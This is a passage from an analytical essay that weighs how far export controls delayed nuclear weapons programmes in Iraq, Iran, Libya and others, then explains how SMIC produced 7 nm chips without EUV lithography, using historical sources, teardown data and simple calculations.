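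The closest thing to an official estimate of the delay comes from the following year. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger advised that refusing the sale of the 7600 would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He thought France might improvise by combining several less advanced American computers it already owned. Kissinger wanted to approve the sale, so he had a reason to play down the effect of a refusal. He was also discussing later weapons, not the first hydrogen bomb.

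De Gaulle's government reacted to France's dependence on American machines by launching a national computing programme in 1966, which *Plan Calcul* (2022) describes as an instrument of national independence. But Mounier-Kuhn notes that the programme aimed at mid-range business computers, and that plans for a large one stayed very vague. France mostly kept buying computers, and by 1969 it had 148 large ones of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

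### Iraq: willing suppliers and a late embargo

Iraq had much less trouble finding suppliers in the 1980s than one might expect. Albright's case histories, which draw on what inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War, are largely about companies that said yes:

- Four German, British and Swiss firms received drawings of components for Iraq's 50 prototype centrifuges.
- H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven employees, took a 27.4 million mark contract for missile-related machines in 1987 and later agreed to provide a machine for making centrifuge rotors.
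- Interatom, a German firm that also built centrifuge cascades, gave a training course to 22 members of the Iraqi programme in 1989. One of them slipped into a cascade hall and copied the arrangement of pipes and valves.
- Degussa and Leybold, also German, offered a foundry suitable for casting bomb components for about $120 million.

Iraq turned down the foundry after its negotiators reported that the companies had seen through their cover story. The negotiators had also worried that the companies might be working for Western intelligence. Controls may therefore have had some effect by making buyers fear exposure, even where a seller was willing.

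The clearest case of denial came at the end of Iraq's programme. A Swiss company, Alwo, was to supply a carbon-fibre winding machine, which a German expert would program to make centrifuge rotors. Albright writes that Iraq invaded Kuwait before the machine arrived, and the resulting sanctions stopped the delivery. War and then inspections ended the programme soon afterwards, so the blocked delivery had almost no time to cause a delay of its own.

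The best-known date for Iraq comes from the IAEA, which concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have had a first bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest if its enrichment work had continued unimpeded. This is a forecast for a programme that the war cut short, and it does not directly measure how much sooner Iraq would have finished without export controls.

The IAEA's estimate lets us check the Office of Technology Assessment's suggestion that, without controls, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. If the IAEA was right, controls would need to have delayed Iraq by at least three and a half years by then. That seems too long, given how many firms were selling to Iraq and that it decided only in 1987 to build the facilities for making weapons.

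Hymans thinks even 1994 was too early. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. He blames Saddam Hussein's government, which divided and bullied its scientists until they lost their enthusiasm. He also notes that after invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to make a single bomb quickly from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before, and made almost no progress. This is good evidence for his view, because Iraq already had the scarcest material.

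The effects of mismanagement and export controls are hard to separate. Hymans himself complains that Iraq's programme came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers. A buyer who has to shop in secret can't easily choose the best firm or complain about bad work, so export controls may have caused some of what looks like incompetence. Hymans is probably still right that management mattered more, because Iraq obtained a lot of good equipment and training and did little with it.

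He also objects to asking when Saddam would have succeeded if left alone after 1991. That requires imagining that Saddam never invaded Kuwait, and he thinks the invasion followed from Saddam's political needs and personality. This is a fair objection to long projections into the 1990s, but it is weaker against asking what controls did in the 1980s, which requires imagining only that a few more sales had gone through.

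### Iran: scarce materials among many other obstacles

Iran's centrifuge programme began with help from Pakistan. Henderson dates the first contacts to 1987 and the shipments of components to between 1989 and 1995. These sales bypassed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Pakistan did not belong to. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) call this second-tier proliferation, in which developing countries trade nuclear technology among themselves and the traditional suppliers have little chance to refuse.

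A country that wants to build centrifuges in quantity still needs strong materials such as maraging steel and carbon fibre. Analysts have often suggested that shortages of these materials limited the number and quality of the centrifuges Iran could build. That's plausible, because rotors need to be strong, but there doesn't seem to be a credible estimate of the effect in years. The shortages may also have affected Iran's enrichment capacity more than the date it first enriched uranium.

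Iran's enrichment programme was slower than Pakistan's. Pakistan went from stolen plans to enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in six or seven years. Iran had enriched uranium to only 4.8 per cent nineteen years after its first contacts with Pakistan. Henderson called the slowness a mystery. Export controls should not get credit for the whole difference, especially since Iran had received Pakistani components and could turn to Russian and Chinese suppliers after the mid-1990s.

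Hymans's explanation is that the country's best scientists were probably reluctant to build a bomb for the ayatollahs, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. A more basic problem is that Iran may not have wanted to finish a weapon as soon as it could, in which case there is no date from which to measure a delay.

The forecasts for Iran are also weak evidence of delay, because an agency that moves a forecast back may be correcting an earlier mistake. In 2005 American intelligence projected that Iran was about a decade from having enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, double its previous estimate of five years. In 2006 a senior Israeli legislator said Iran might be a year from developing a bomb. By January 2013 Israeli intelligence had moved its earliest date for an Iranian bomb to 2015 or 2016.

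Factors other than supply controls also slowed Iran. Saboteurs damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed Iranian scientists. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted temporary limits on its enrichment. From June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Any delay from these causes should be counted separately.

Attacks interact with supply controls. If Iran can't easily buy more carbon fibre, it takes longer to replace a destroyed centrifuge, so some of the delay that people attribute to an attack is really due to the shortage. Attacks can also provoke a greater effort. Hymans writes that many students reportedly switched to nuclear subjects after the killing of one young engineer, and he warned in 2013 that bombing could speed up Iran's first weapon. Even a reliable estimate of the damage from a strike would therefore give only the gross delay, without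 subtracting any speed-up that the strike provoked.

### Libya: a centrifuge plant in crates

Supply controls largely failed to keep nuclear technology from Libya. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from A. Q. Khan's network, and it also received a bomb design. Braun and Chyba feared that networks like Khan's would eventually make export controls irrelevant.

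Libya obtained equipment for its nuclear programme but made almost no progress, and Muammar Qaddafi gave the programme up in 2003. IAEA inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its original packing crates. Pakistan had to find or make the parts itself, yet its main enrichment plant was running about four years after Khan came home with the plans.

Nobody has published a convincing figure for how long export controls delayed Libya, and it's not clear what such a figure would mean. Controls presumably pushed Libya towards a black-market seller, who could offer less help with installation than an ordinary contractor. But the main constraint was that Libya couldn't use what it had bought. If the established suppliers had sold it the same equipment in 1997, it would probably still have had no working plant in 2003.

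### The estimates side by side

The last column below gives rough limits based on the dates above, except for Pakistan, where an official estimate exists.

| Programme | What suppliers withheld | Figure on offer | What happened | What else slowed it | Delay due to denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Uranium ore, from 1944 | About 20 years to a bomb (forecast credited to Groves); at least 1 year saved by German uranium | Test in 1949 | No crash programme until 1945; few instruments | No estimate; at most 1 to 2 years |
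| China | Soviet help, from 1959–60 | None for the delay | Test in 1964, 3 years ahead of target | Political interference | No estimate; less than 5 years, probably much less |
| France | Large computers for weapons design, from 1965 | "Somewhat" slower (Kissinger, on later weapons) | Hydrogen bomb test in 1968 | Little official support until 1966; a missing idea | No estimate; at most about 1 year |
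| Pakistan | Centrifuge parts and related goods, from 1978 | About 2 years (Williamson) | Enough HEU for a bomb by 1982 or 1983 | Trouble with centrifuge vibration | 0 to 2 years, more likely under 1 |
| Iraq | Little before 1990; sanctions afterwards | Bomb in 1994 at the earliest (IAEA forecast) | No bomb; war and inspections ended the programme | Mismanagement | No estimate |
| Iran | Maraging steel and carbon fibre | None for the delay; forecasts of 1 to 10 years to a bomb or its material (2005–06) | No known bomb | Possibly reluctant scientists; sabotage, negotiated limits and military strikes | No estimate |
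| Libya | Open sales of enrichment equipment | None | Gave up in 2003 | Inability to use what it bought | No estimate; probably small |

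## Did supply controls cause the general slowdown in nuclear programmes?

Most of the individual histories give no usable figure for delay, so it may help to compare many programmes at once. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counted 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that began after a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years on average. Six others had ended without a bomb, and Iran's was unresolved.

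One would expect nuclear programmes to have sped up by the 1970s, when most of the scientific secrets of the first projects were public and engineers had better tools. Instead, they slowed down at about the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force, in 1970, and the main exporters started meeting in London, in 1975. This timing is consistent with supply controls having caused the ten-year difference between the two averages, but it doesn't prove that they did.

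### Why ten years is not the delay

Three successes are too few for a stable average. If one had taken nine years longer for some local reason, the average would have risen by three years. The seventeen-year figure also leaves out the projects that failed, which were most of the projects since 1970, because they have no completion dates. Counting them as very slow projects wouldn't solve this, since they stopped for different reasons. Iraq lost a war, for example, while Libya's leader gave up.

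The start dates are partly a matter of judgement. Yugoslavia ran a suspicious nuclear programme from the late 1940s, but its president, Tito, explicitly ordered a bomb only later. If the earlier work were counted as a dedicated project, the early group would no longer have a perfect record. Hymans says the general pattern holds under other ways of coding the cases, and it probably does, because the gap is so wide.

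A bigger problem is that most of the early projects were in developed countries and most of the later ones were in developing countries. Measuring the delay would require knowing how long the later states would have taken with free access to nuclear goods. They might have needed more than seven years because they had less industry than Britain or France, or fewer because they had more to copy. So ten years isn't even a firm upper limit on the delay. If Pakistan could have finished in five years without hindrance, a seventeen-year programme would include twelve years of delay from all causes.

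### Were the controls strong enough?

The case for crediting controls and safeguards rests mainly on timing. Nuclear programmes slowed as nearly every state joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, and as exporters began to restrict what they sold. Hymans objects that these measures were "quite feeble until the early 1990s". Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew how large Iraq's project was until after the 1991 Gulf War. Yet the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, so he thinks something else must have caused most of it.

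This is a strong objection to crediting the slowdown to inspections or to the list of dual-use goods, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted only in 1992. It is weaker against the controls on plutonium, which came earlier. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, describes those controls in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Supplier countries replaced research reactors that made weapons-grade plutonium with models that made plutonium only very slowly. For electricity, they promoted the light-water reactor, which needs new fuel only every year or two. An operator who wanted weapons-grade plutonium would have to refuel it more often, which would raise suspicion. In the 1970s the United States also gave up reprocessing its own spent fuel to help establish a norm against the practice.

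These measures could have slowed projects well before the 1990s. But they also gave countries a civilian reason to want enrichment, because the reactors that were bad at making plutonium needed enriched uranium as fuel. At the same time, the gas centrifuge was making enrichment cheap. Pakistan and South Africa both used highly enriched uranium in their first weapons. How long the plutonium controls delayed such states therefore depends on how much harder the centrifuge route was than the plutonium route they would otherwise have taken.

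### Political interference in technical work

Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to management. In his account, the American, Soviet, British and French projects went quickly because their scientists and engineers controlled their own work and took pride in it. He traces this to what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational institutions, which deter politicians from meddling in technical decisions. Most developing countries instead have "neopatrimonial" institutions, in which a powerful leader can interfere as he likes. Such a leader tends to promote flatterers over competent professionals, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes.

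He points out that the states that built a bomb had a lower average income per head when they started ($3,773 in 1990 dollars) than those that failed ($5,520), so a simple lack of money doesn't explain the failures. India also fits his theory. It was a developing country, but it had inherited a strong civil service from British rule, and it tested a device ten years after starting its explosives project. Yugoslavia had a different version of the problem, because thousands of its scientists and engineers left. It had sent many young scientists to Western laboratories, where they learned useful nuclear techniques but also that they could have better careers abroad.

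Other analysts agree that organisation matters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) lists the ability to manage long and complex projects among the non-technical factors that may largely determine whether a country succeeds. It also lists foreign business contacts and hard currency, which a programme needs for its imports.

One weakness of the theory is that historians judge how well a project was run after they know how it ended, which makes it easy to find good management in a success. Another is how it handles exceptions. Mao's China had the wrong kind of institutions and succeeded anyway, which Hymans explains by the exceptional talent of one general. Hymans also classifies Stalin's Soviet Union as a case of professional autonomy. Both readings may be right, but a theory that allows such exceptions is hard to test on 17 cases.

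It is also difficult to separate the effects of bad management from those of export controls. Developing countries typically have weaker institutions than developed ones. They also make fewer of their own machine tools and special metals, so they suffer more when suppliers refuse to sell. Both explanations therefore predict that developing countries will be slow. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose denial adds three months to every attempt at making a difficult part. A well-run team that succeeds at the first attempt loses three months, but a badly run team that needs four attempts loses a year. There is no single correct way to divide that year between the controls and the management.

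### Leaders who chose to go slowly

Both explanations assume leaders wanted a bomb as soon as possible. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch disputes this in her book *Nuclear Decisions*. In her account, leaders make a series of decisions to speed a programme up or reverse it. They depend on information from the armed forces and nuclear scientists, who slant it to suit their own interests. They also respond to political, legal and normative constraints from abroad, which she thinks tightened in 1965 and again in 1975.

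If she is right, a long programme may include years in which nobody was trying to finish it. If a government takes seventeen years but puts the work on hold for six, refusals to sell it parts can't explain those six years. Evidence of this is hard to collect because it depends on what a few people believed and said in private. At least one reviewer has complained that some of her cases, including a Soviet decision of 1942, are thinly sourced.

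There is better evidence that states often hold back after they have the technology. Volpe (2015) writes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that the few countries that can produce bomb material have tended for five decades to delay or forgo using it for weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries with centrifuges have stopped short of a bomb. He thinks the best explanation is that many value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States.

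The threat of punishment may have had a similar effect. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that economic and political sanctions have worked but that selection effects hide most of their success. A state that fears sanctions may never start a project, so it doesn't appear in a list of projects. The states that do start are disproportionately those that sanctions could not deter. This could help explain why the later group did so badly, if the countries with the best industry and the closest ties to the West were the ones that never started. However, these sanctions affect a state's willingness to pursue a project, so any slowdown they caused isn't a delay from supply controls.

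The explanations overlap here too. If export controls make a programme expensive and embarrassing, a leader may choose to slow it down.

### Twenty centrifuge programmes

A more direct test of supply controls is what states managed without foreign help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of gas centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or any material that export controls could stop.

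Kemp's chapter in the Sokolski volume gives the main counts. Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with small, simple machines that export rules don't effectively control. Without foreign help, 14 developed them to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one to two years. The counts vary slightly between accounts, but none of Kemp's conclusions depends on the difference. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives 13 countries without outside help, and Kemp spoke of 21 programmes in the MIT interview.

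Early controls on centrifuge knowledge worked badly. Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists perfected the basic design in 1953. The Soviet Union sent the prisoners home in 1956, and within a year their ideas had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. The United States then hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the centrifuge at the University of Virginia, and published his reports between 1958 and 1960. Washington soon tried to make centrifuge research secret throughout the West, but it was too late. France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and others started programmes, most of which used the published reports.

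Kemp's explanation, which Nextgov's *Expert* quotes, is that the technologies needed for a weapon "have remained static" while states' own abilities have steadily grown. A simple model makes the consequence for delay clearer. Let $R$ be the technical ability that a basic centrifuge requires, and let a state's ability grow by $g$ each year. Suppose that foreign help can make up for a shortfall of $h$. With help, the state can begin once its ability reaches $R-h$, and without help it must wait until it reaches $R$. The longest delay that denial can cause is then

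$$\text{delay}_{\max} = \frac{h}{g}$$

Supply controls do not delay a country that has already passed $R$. On this view, they had the most effect on the least industrial countries, and that effect shrank as those countries developed. Kemp dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s. This makes it harder to credit controls with the general slowdown, which happened while the technical barrier was falling.

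The comparison also has a selection problem, because many of the fourteen were rich industrial countries, while most of the states that wanted weapons after 1970 were not. Success in Sweden or Japan is weak evidence of how a sanctioned developing country would manage. China and India are more relevant, and according to Kemp both had centrifuge programmes before they received any foreign assistance, as did Brazil.

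### What secrecy was worth, according to Union Carbide

Two of the once-secret American studies come unusually close to estimating delay. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US government's nuclear agency, asked its contractor Union Carbide how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant that could supply a weapons programme. The National Security Archive (2012) published the results from 1960 and 1964. The 1964 study gave separate estimates for countries with and without technical knowledge of American work.

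| Type of country, with examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work | Implied value of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years | About 2 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment | Prevention |

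The engineers' forecasts imply that American secrecy, if it had held, would have delayed a capable country by two or three years. The first study was more optimistic than the second, which suggests that the numbers could easily be wrong by a few years. Even so, the estimate for an intermediate country with inside knowledge was roughly right for Pakistan, which needed six or seven years after Khan brought home the stolen plans.

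The bottom row shows countries that could not have built a centrifuge plant alone in the early 1960s. Denying them advisers and equipment would have kept them from building one for as long as their industry stayed at that level. Kemp thinks few countries are still in that position.

### From one centrifuge to a working plant

Once a centrifuge prototype works in a laboratory, building a plant still requires connecting machines into a cascade and keeping them all running. Union Carbide regarded this as a separate problem in 1960, when there was no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. An expert team could manage it. According to the National Security Archive, which takes these details from Kemp, no more than 15 people at the company learned to make all the components and ran a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency in about 15 months.

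Developing countries took much longer. If Pakistan spent the one to two years on prototypes that Kemp considers normal, it then needed at least four more years to produce enough HEU for a bomb. Wood and colleagues report that Iran was still building its two plants in 2003, after more than 15 years of work. Export denial could have its largest effect during the move from prototypes to a full plant, because a plant needs thousands of identical rotors, bearings and inverters, while a laboratory needs only a few. Carlson (2022) still describes the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing as "a major obstacle" to the spread of nuclear weapons.

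Kemp argues that a small plant of simple machines would be enough for a state that wants a few bombs. In a passage of his article reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), he compares such a plant with the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used an older method, gaseous diffusion, and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. A centrifuge plant able to make material for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. He thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. That figure is for people who already know what they're doing, so it excludes the cost of learning.

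He does accept that controls still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges. One can estimate roughly what that is worth in time. Union Carbide aimed for a rotor speed of 450 metres per second. If a state can't buy the strong materials this requires and has to settle for, say, 350 metres per second, its output, which varies roughly with the square of the speed, falls to

$$\left(\frac{350}{450}\right)^2 \approx 0.60$$

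of what it would have been. A plant that would have made enough HEU for a bomb in 12 months would need about 20 months with the same number of slower machines. The denial then costs eight months, unless the state avoids the delay by building about 65 per cent more machines. For a larger arsenal, the loss of output continues for as long as the plant runs.

According to Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Kemp also accepts that a state that has to develop centrifuges alone must spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. Kemp told MIT News that running a research and development programme remains the hard part, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for this reason. He added that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse. This brings his position quite close to Hymans's.

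### Did states that got help do better?

If denying help slows a programme, providing it should speed one up. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, has argued that states which received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Assistance*, Matthew Fuhrmann argues more broadly that even civilian "Atoms for Peace" programmes have contributed to proliferation. These findings support the basic idea behind supply controls, but a higher likelihood of getting the bomb can't be converted directly into years of delay.

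Suppliers also don't choose their customers at random. According to IGERT, the American graduate training scheme that supported his doctoral work, Kroenig himself thinks suppliers provide sensitive help for balance-of-power reasons. A state that gets help for strategic reasons may have dangerous enemies and so want the bomb more than most, which might have made it more likely to succeed even without the help.

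The same difficulty affects research on IAEA assistance. *Research*, Kaplow's summary of his publications, describes his study with Robert Brown of the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle was a significant factor in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. This finding concerns which states start a programme. A state that already wanted a bomb would also have good reason to ask for such help. In later work, Kaplow trained statistical models of proliferation on data from one period and tested them on others. He found that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so a result that pools cases from 1945 onwards may be a poor guide to the period when export controls existed.

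Kemp doubts that foreign help usually saved much time. He argues in the Sokolski volume that the advanced design Khan stole was so difficult to make that it probably slowed Pakistan down compared with developing a simple machine. Khan's later customers got incomplete instructions for the same troublesome design. Among the recipients of black-market help, only South Africa and Iraq seem to have received advice good and timely enough to give them a useful centrifuge capability sooner, and it came from experienced German engineers. If Kemp is right about Pakistan, an effective ban on stolen designs could have given it the bomb sooner. That conclusion may go too far, since Khan also brought home information about suppliers and Pakistan succeeded fairly quickly, but Kemp's argument is a good reason not to assume that foreign help always saves time.

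Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) makes the best general argument for supply controls. She argues that nuclear weapons spread more easily when many suppliers compete, because a buyer can use rival offers to get better goods on looser conditions. A buyer who invites four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose from 210 different groups of bidders. If a cartel removes five of the suppliers, only five groups remain. The great powers have an interest in limiting this competition, but they can do so only when they aren't competing too intensely with each other.

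Her theory predicts more new nuclear states in the early Cold War than later, and she finds seven between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, or about 2.3, 1.3 and 0.4 per decade. The pattern fits her theory, which also answers part of Hymans's objection, because superpower pressure on suppliers could have worked in the 1970s even though inspections were weak. However, these are essentially the same ten successes that Hymans counted, grouped by when each state got the bomb instead of when its programme started, so her figures aren't independent evidence of a slowdown. She also deliberately leaves aside why states want nuclear weapons, and a fall in the number of states that wanted them would produce the same decline.

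### The range of delay

The evidence is consistent with a delay of zero to about three years for a reasonably well-run centrifuge programme. The lower end comes from Kemp's fourteen countries, which managed without help, and the upper end from Union Carbide's estimate for a highly industrial country without American knowledge. The estimate for Pakistan, zero to two years, falls within this range. After 1960 no state faced a complete denial of knowledge, because Zippe's reports were public, so the largest figures for denied knowledge and denied parts should not be added together to give five years. A three-year delay would account for less than a third of the difference between Hymans's averages.

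Sagan, a political scientist who has studied how quickly states could build a bomb, calls the question "poorly understood", and the range is only a rough estimate. It applies least well to states that had little industry or constantly interfered with their own engineers. Denial may have delayed these states by much more than three years, or stopped them entirely, but most of their projects ended without a bomb, so the delay can't be calculated from a completion date. No comparable study exists for plutonium programmes, where the upper limit could be higher because suppliers could refuse to sell a whole reactor or reprocessing plant.

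## How did China make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines?

The chip controls are newer than the nuclear ones, but their results are easier to inspect, because anyone can buy a Huawei phone, cut its processor open and measure under an electron microscope how finely it was printed. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's processors and has shipped three versions of a 7 nm process since 2021 without using EUV. It printed the finest layers in several passes on immersion DUV machines, which it could still buy from ASML.

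### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe the limit of a lithography machine by its smallest half-pitch, which is half the spacing of repeated lines:

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, $NA$, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. It stays below 1 in air, but water lets an immersion machine reach 1.35. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else, such as the design of the mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the quality of the light-sensitive coating. Optics sets a floor of 0.25 for repeated lines, and 0.28 is demanding but realistic. With that value, immersion DUV and EUV give

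$$0.28 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 40 \text{ nm} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.28 \times \frac{13.5}{0.33} \approx 11.5 \text{ nm}$$

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but EUV machines print lines only about three and a half times finer because they have a much smaller numerical aperture.

The pitch, or distance from one line to the next, is twice the half-pitch. The smallest pitch a single exposure can print is therefore about 80 nm with immersion DUV and 23 nm with EUV. A 7 nm chip needs a pitch of about 40 nm in its lowest wiring, which is half the smallest pitch a single DUV exposure can print.

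### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

To get finer lines, the foundry prints temporary lines 80 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. Each temporary line leaves behind two thin walls of film, so the pitch falls to 40 nm and the half-pitch to $40/2 = 20$ nm. If the foundry treats these walls as temporary lines and repeats the procedure, the half-pitch falls to $40/4 = 10$ nm.

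Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured the layers of SMIC's newest process, N+3, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their results fit these limits well:

| Method | Smallest half-pitch | Smallest pitch | Layers of N+3 that seem to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, single exposure | 40 nm | 80 nm | Middle wiring layers (80 nm and above) |
| DUV, double patterning | 20 nm | 40 nm | Second and third wiring layers (38 and 40 nm) |
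| DUV, quadruple patterning | 10 nm | 20 nm | Transistor fins (32 nm) and lowest wiring layer (32.5 nm) |
| EUV, single exposure | 11.5 nm | 23 nm | None |

The fins are thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. SMIC does not publish its methods, so Ahmad and Wagner inferred them from the spacing. For example, the 32 nm spacing between fins matches a 128 nm spacing between temporary lines, divided by four. The 38 nm layer is slightly finer than the table allows for double patterning. Making it that way implies a $k_1$ of about 0.27, which is possible but leaves little margin.

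In theory, quadruple patterning with DUV can print finer lines than a single EUV exposure. Foundries still prefer EUV because the extra steps in quadruple patterning add cost.

### What the extra passes cost

The thin walls form closed loops around each temporary line, so the foundry needs more masks to cut the loops in the right places. Each mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer. An alignment error of 3 nm takes up 7.5 per cent of a 40 nm gap but about 19 per cent of a 16 nm gap. Samirul Ariff Othman, an analyst interviewed by Kwang and Lee in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, therefore expects more alignment errors and defects, and lower yields, than with EUV.

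Small losses also multiply. As an illustration, suppose a process needs ten extra passes and 99 per cent of chips survive each one:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

A foundry that would have got 70 good chips out of 100 now gets 63. If only 98 per cent of chips survive each pass, it gets 57.

The extra passes also take up machine time. If a wafer needs 60 passes through the lithography machine instead of 50, the machine finishes a sixth fewer wafers in the same time. Multi-patterning therefore raises the cost of each wafer and results in fewer wafers, with fewer working chips on each.

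### SMIC's record since 2021

SMIC was following a route that TSMC had already shown to work. TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, also used DUV, as Killian (2026) points out in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. TSMC introduced EUV a year later, in an improved version called N7+.

The first evidence came from a chip in a Bitcoin mining machine, which the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights took apart. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* identified the chip's process as SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, and the news spread in July 2022. SMIC had been shipping the chip for a year by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, which also reported TechInsights' first impression that the process was a "close copy" of TSMC's.

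The mining chip may not have been truly 7 nm. Such chips are easier to make than phone processors, and TechInsights said only that it might lead to a true 7 nm process with dense memory as well as logic. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that the chip's fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its gates and a key wiring layer had the same spacing as in that process. On those measurements alone, the chip belonged to the earlier 10 nm generation.

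The Kirin 9000S, which Huawei launched in a phone in August 2023, largely settled whether China could make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. SMIC made it on N+2, a second version of the process. The density of a chip's logic varies inversely with the area of its basic cell (gate spacing times cell height). Ahmad and Wagner's measurements therefore imply roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, close to TSMC's N7.

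N+3 followed in November 2025, in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner put its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. That is an achievement because N6 uses EUV for several layers, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* in Tom's Hardware. SMIC reached this density partly by using only two fins per transistor and placing electrical contacts directly on top of the active gates, which makes each cell shorter.

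Intel's newest process can pack in far more transistors than N+3, although N+3's lowest wiring is finer (32.5 nm against 36 nm). Intel moved the power supply to the back of the chip, so it can use wider spacing at the front. Some headlines made stronger claims for N+3 based on its finer wiring, but that comparison is misleading. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

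The newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026. TechNode (2026) reports Huawei's claim that stacking two layers of circuits raised its density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Those figures are not comparable with the teardown's, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers over the same area. A leaker quoted by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」…分析機構稱是工程挑戰*) says that SMIC makes the logic layer with its N+3 process and the memory layer with the older N+2. If so, the chip is an advance in packaging and design, and SMIC's lithography has not advanced since 2025.

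### The lag in years

The table sets each step beside the date when TSMC reached something similar.

| SMIC's step | Date | TSMC's equivalent | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining chip on first 7 nm process | July 2021 | Start of N7 production | April 2018 | About 3 years |
| Kirin 9000S on N+2 | August 2023 | Kirin 980, Huawei's first phone chip on N7 | Autumn 2018 | About 5 years |
| Kirin 9030 on N+3 | November 2025 | Start of N6 production | Late 2020 | About 5 years |

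The three-year figure is the least reliable because Jones doubts whether the mining chip matched N7. Five years is a better estimate of the manufacturing lag at 7 nm.

The lag looks different for finished products. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 performed about as well as three-year-old flagship Android phones. Its graphics processor roughly matched Apple's 2022 phone chip in one test. But its fastest processor core did about as much work per clock cycle as a 2021 design, and the main core of Apple's 2020 M1 chip was 57 per cent faster at similar power. The Kirin's lag therefore ranged from three to more than five years, depending on the measurement.

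The biggest shortfall is in energy efficiency. One of Apple's current low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of electricity. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and some from the manufacturing process, but the two effects can't be fully separated using the teardown.

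Huawei has been set back more than SMIC. TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 on a 5 nm process in 2020, before American rules stopped it from making Huawei's chips. Six years later, Huawei still can't get an equivalent process from SMIC. The rule against foreign foundries serving Huawei caused that loss, because TSMC already had EUV machines.

### Yield, cost and capacity

Public figures on yield are much less reliable than those on density, because outsiders can measure a chip's dimensions but only the foundry knows how many chips it threw away.

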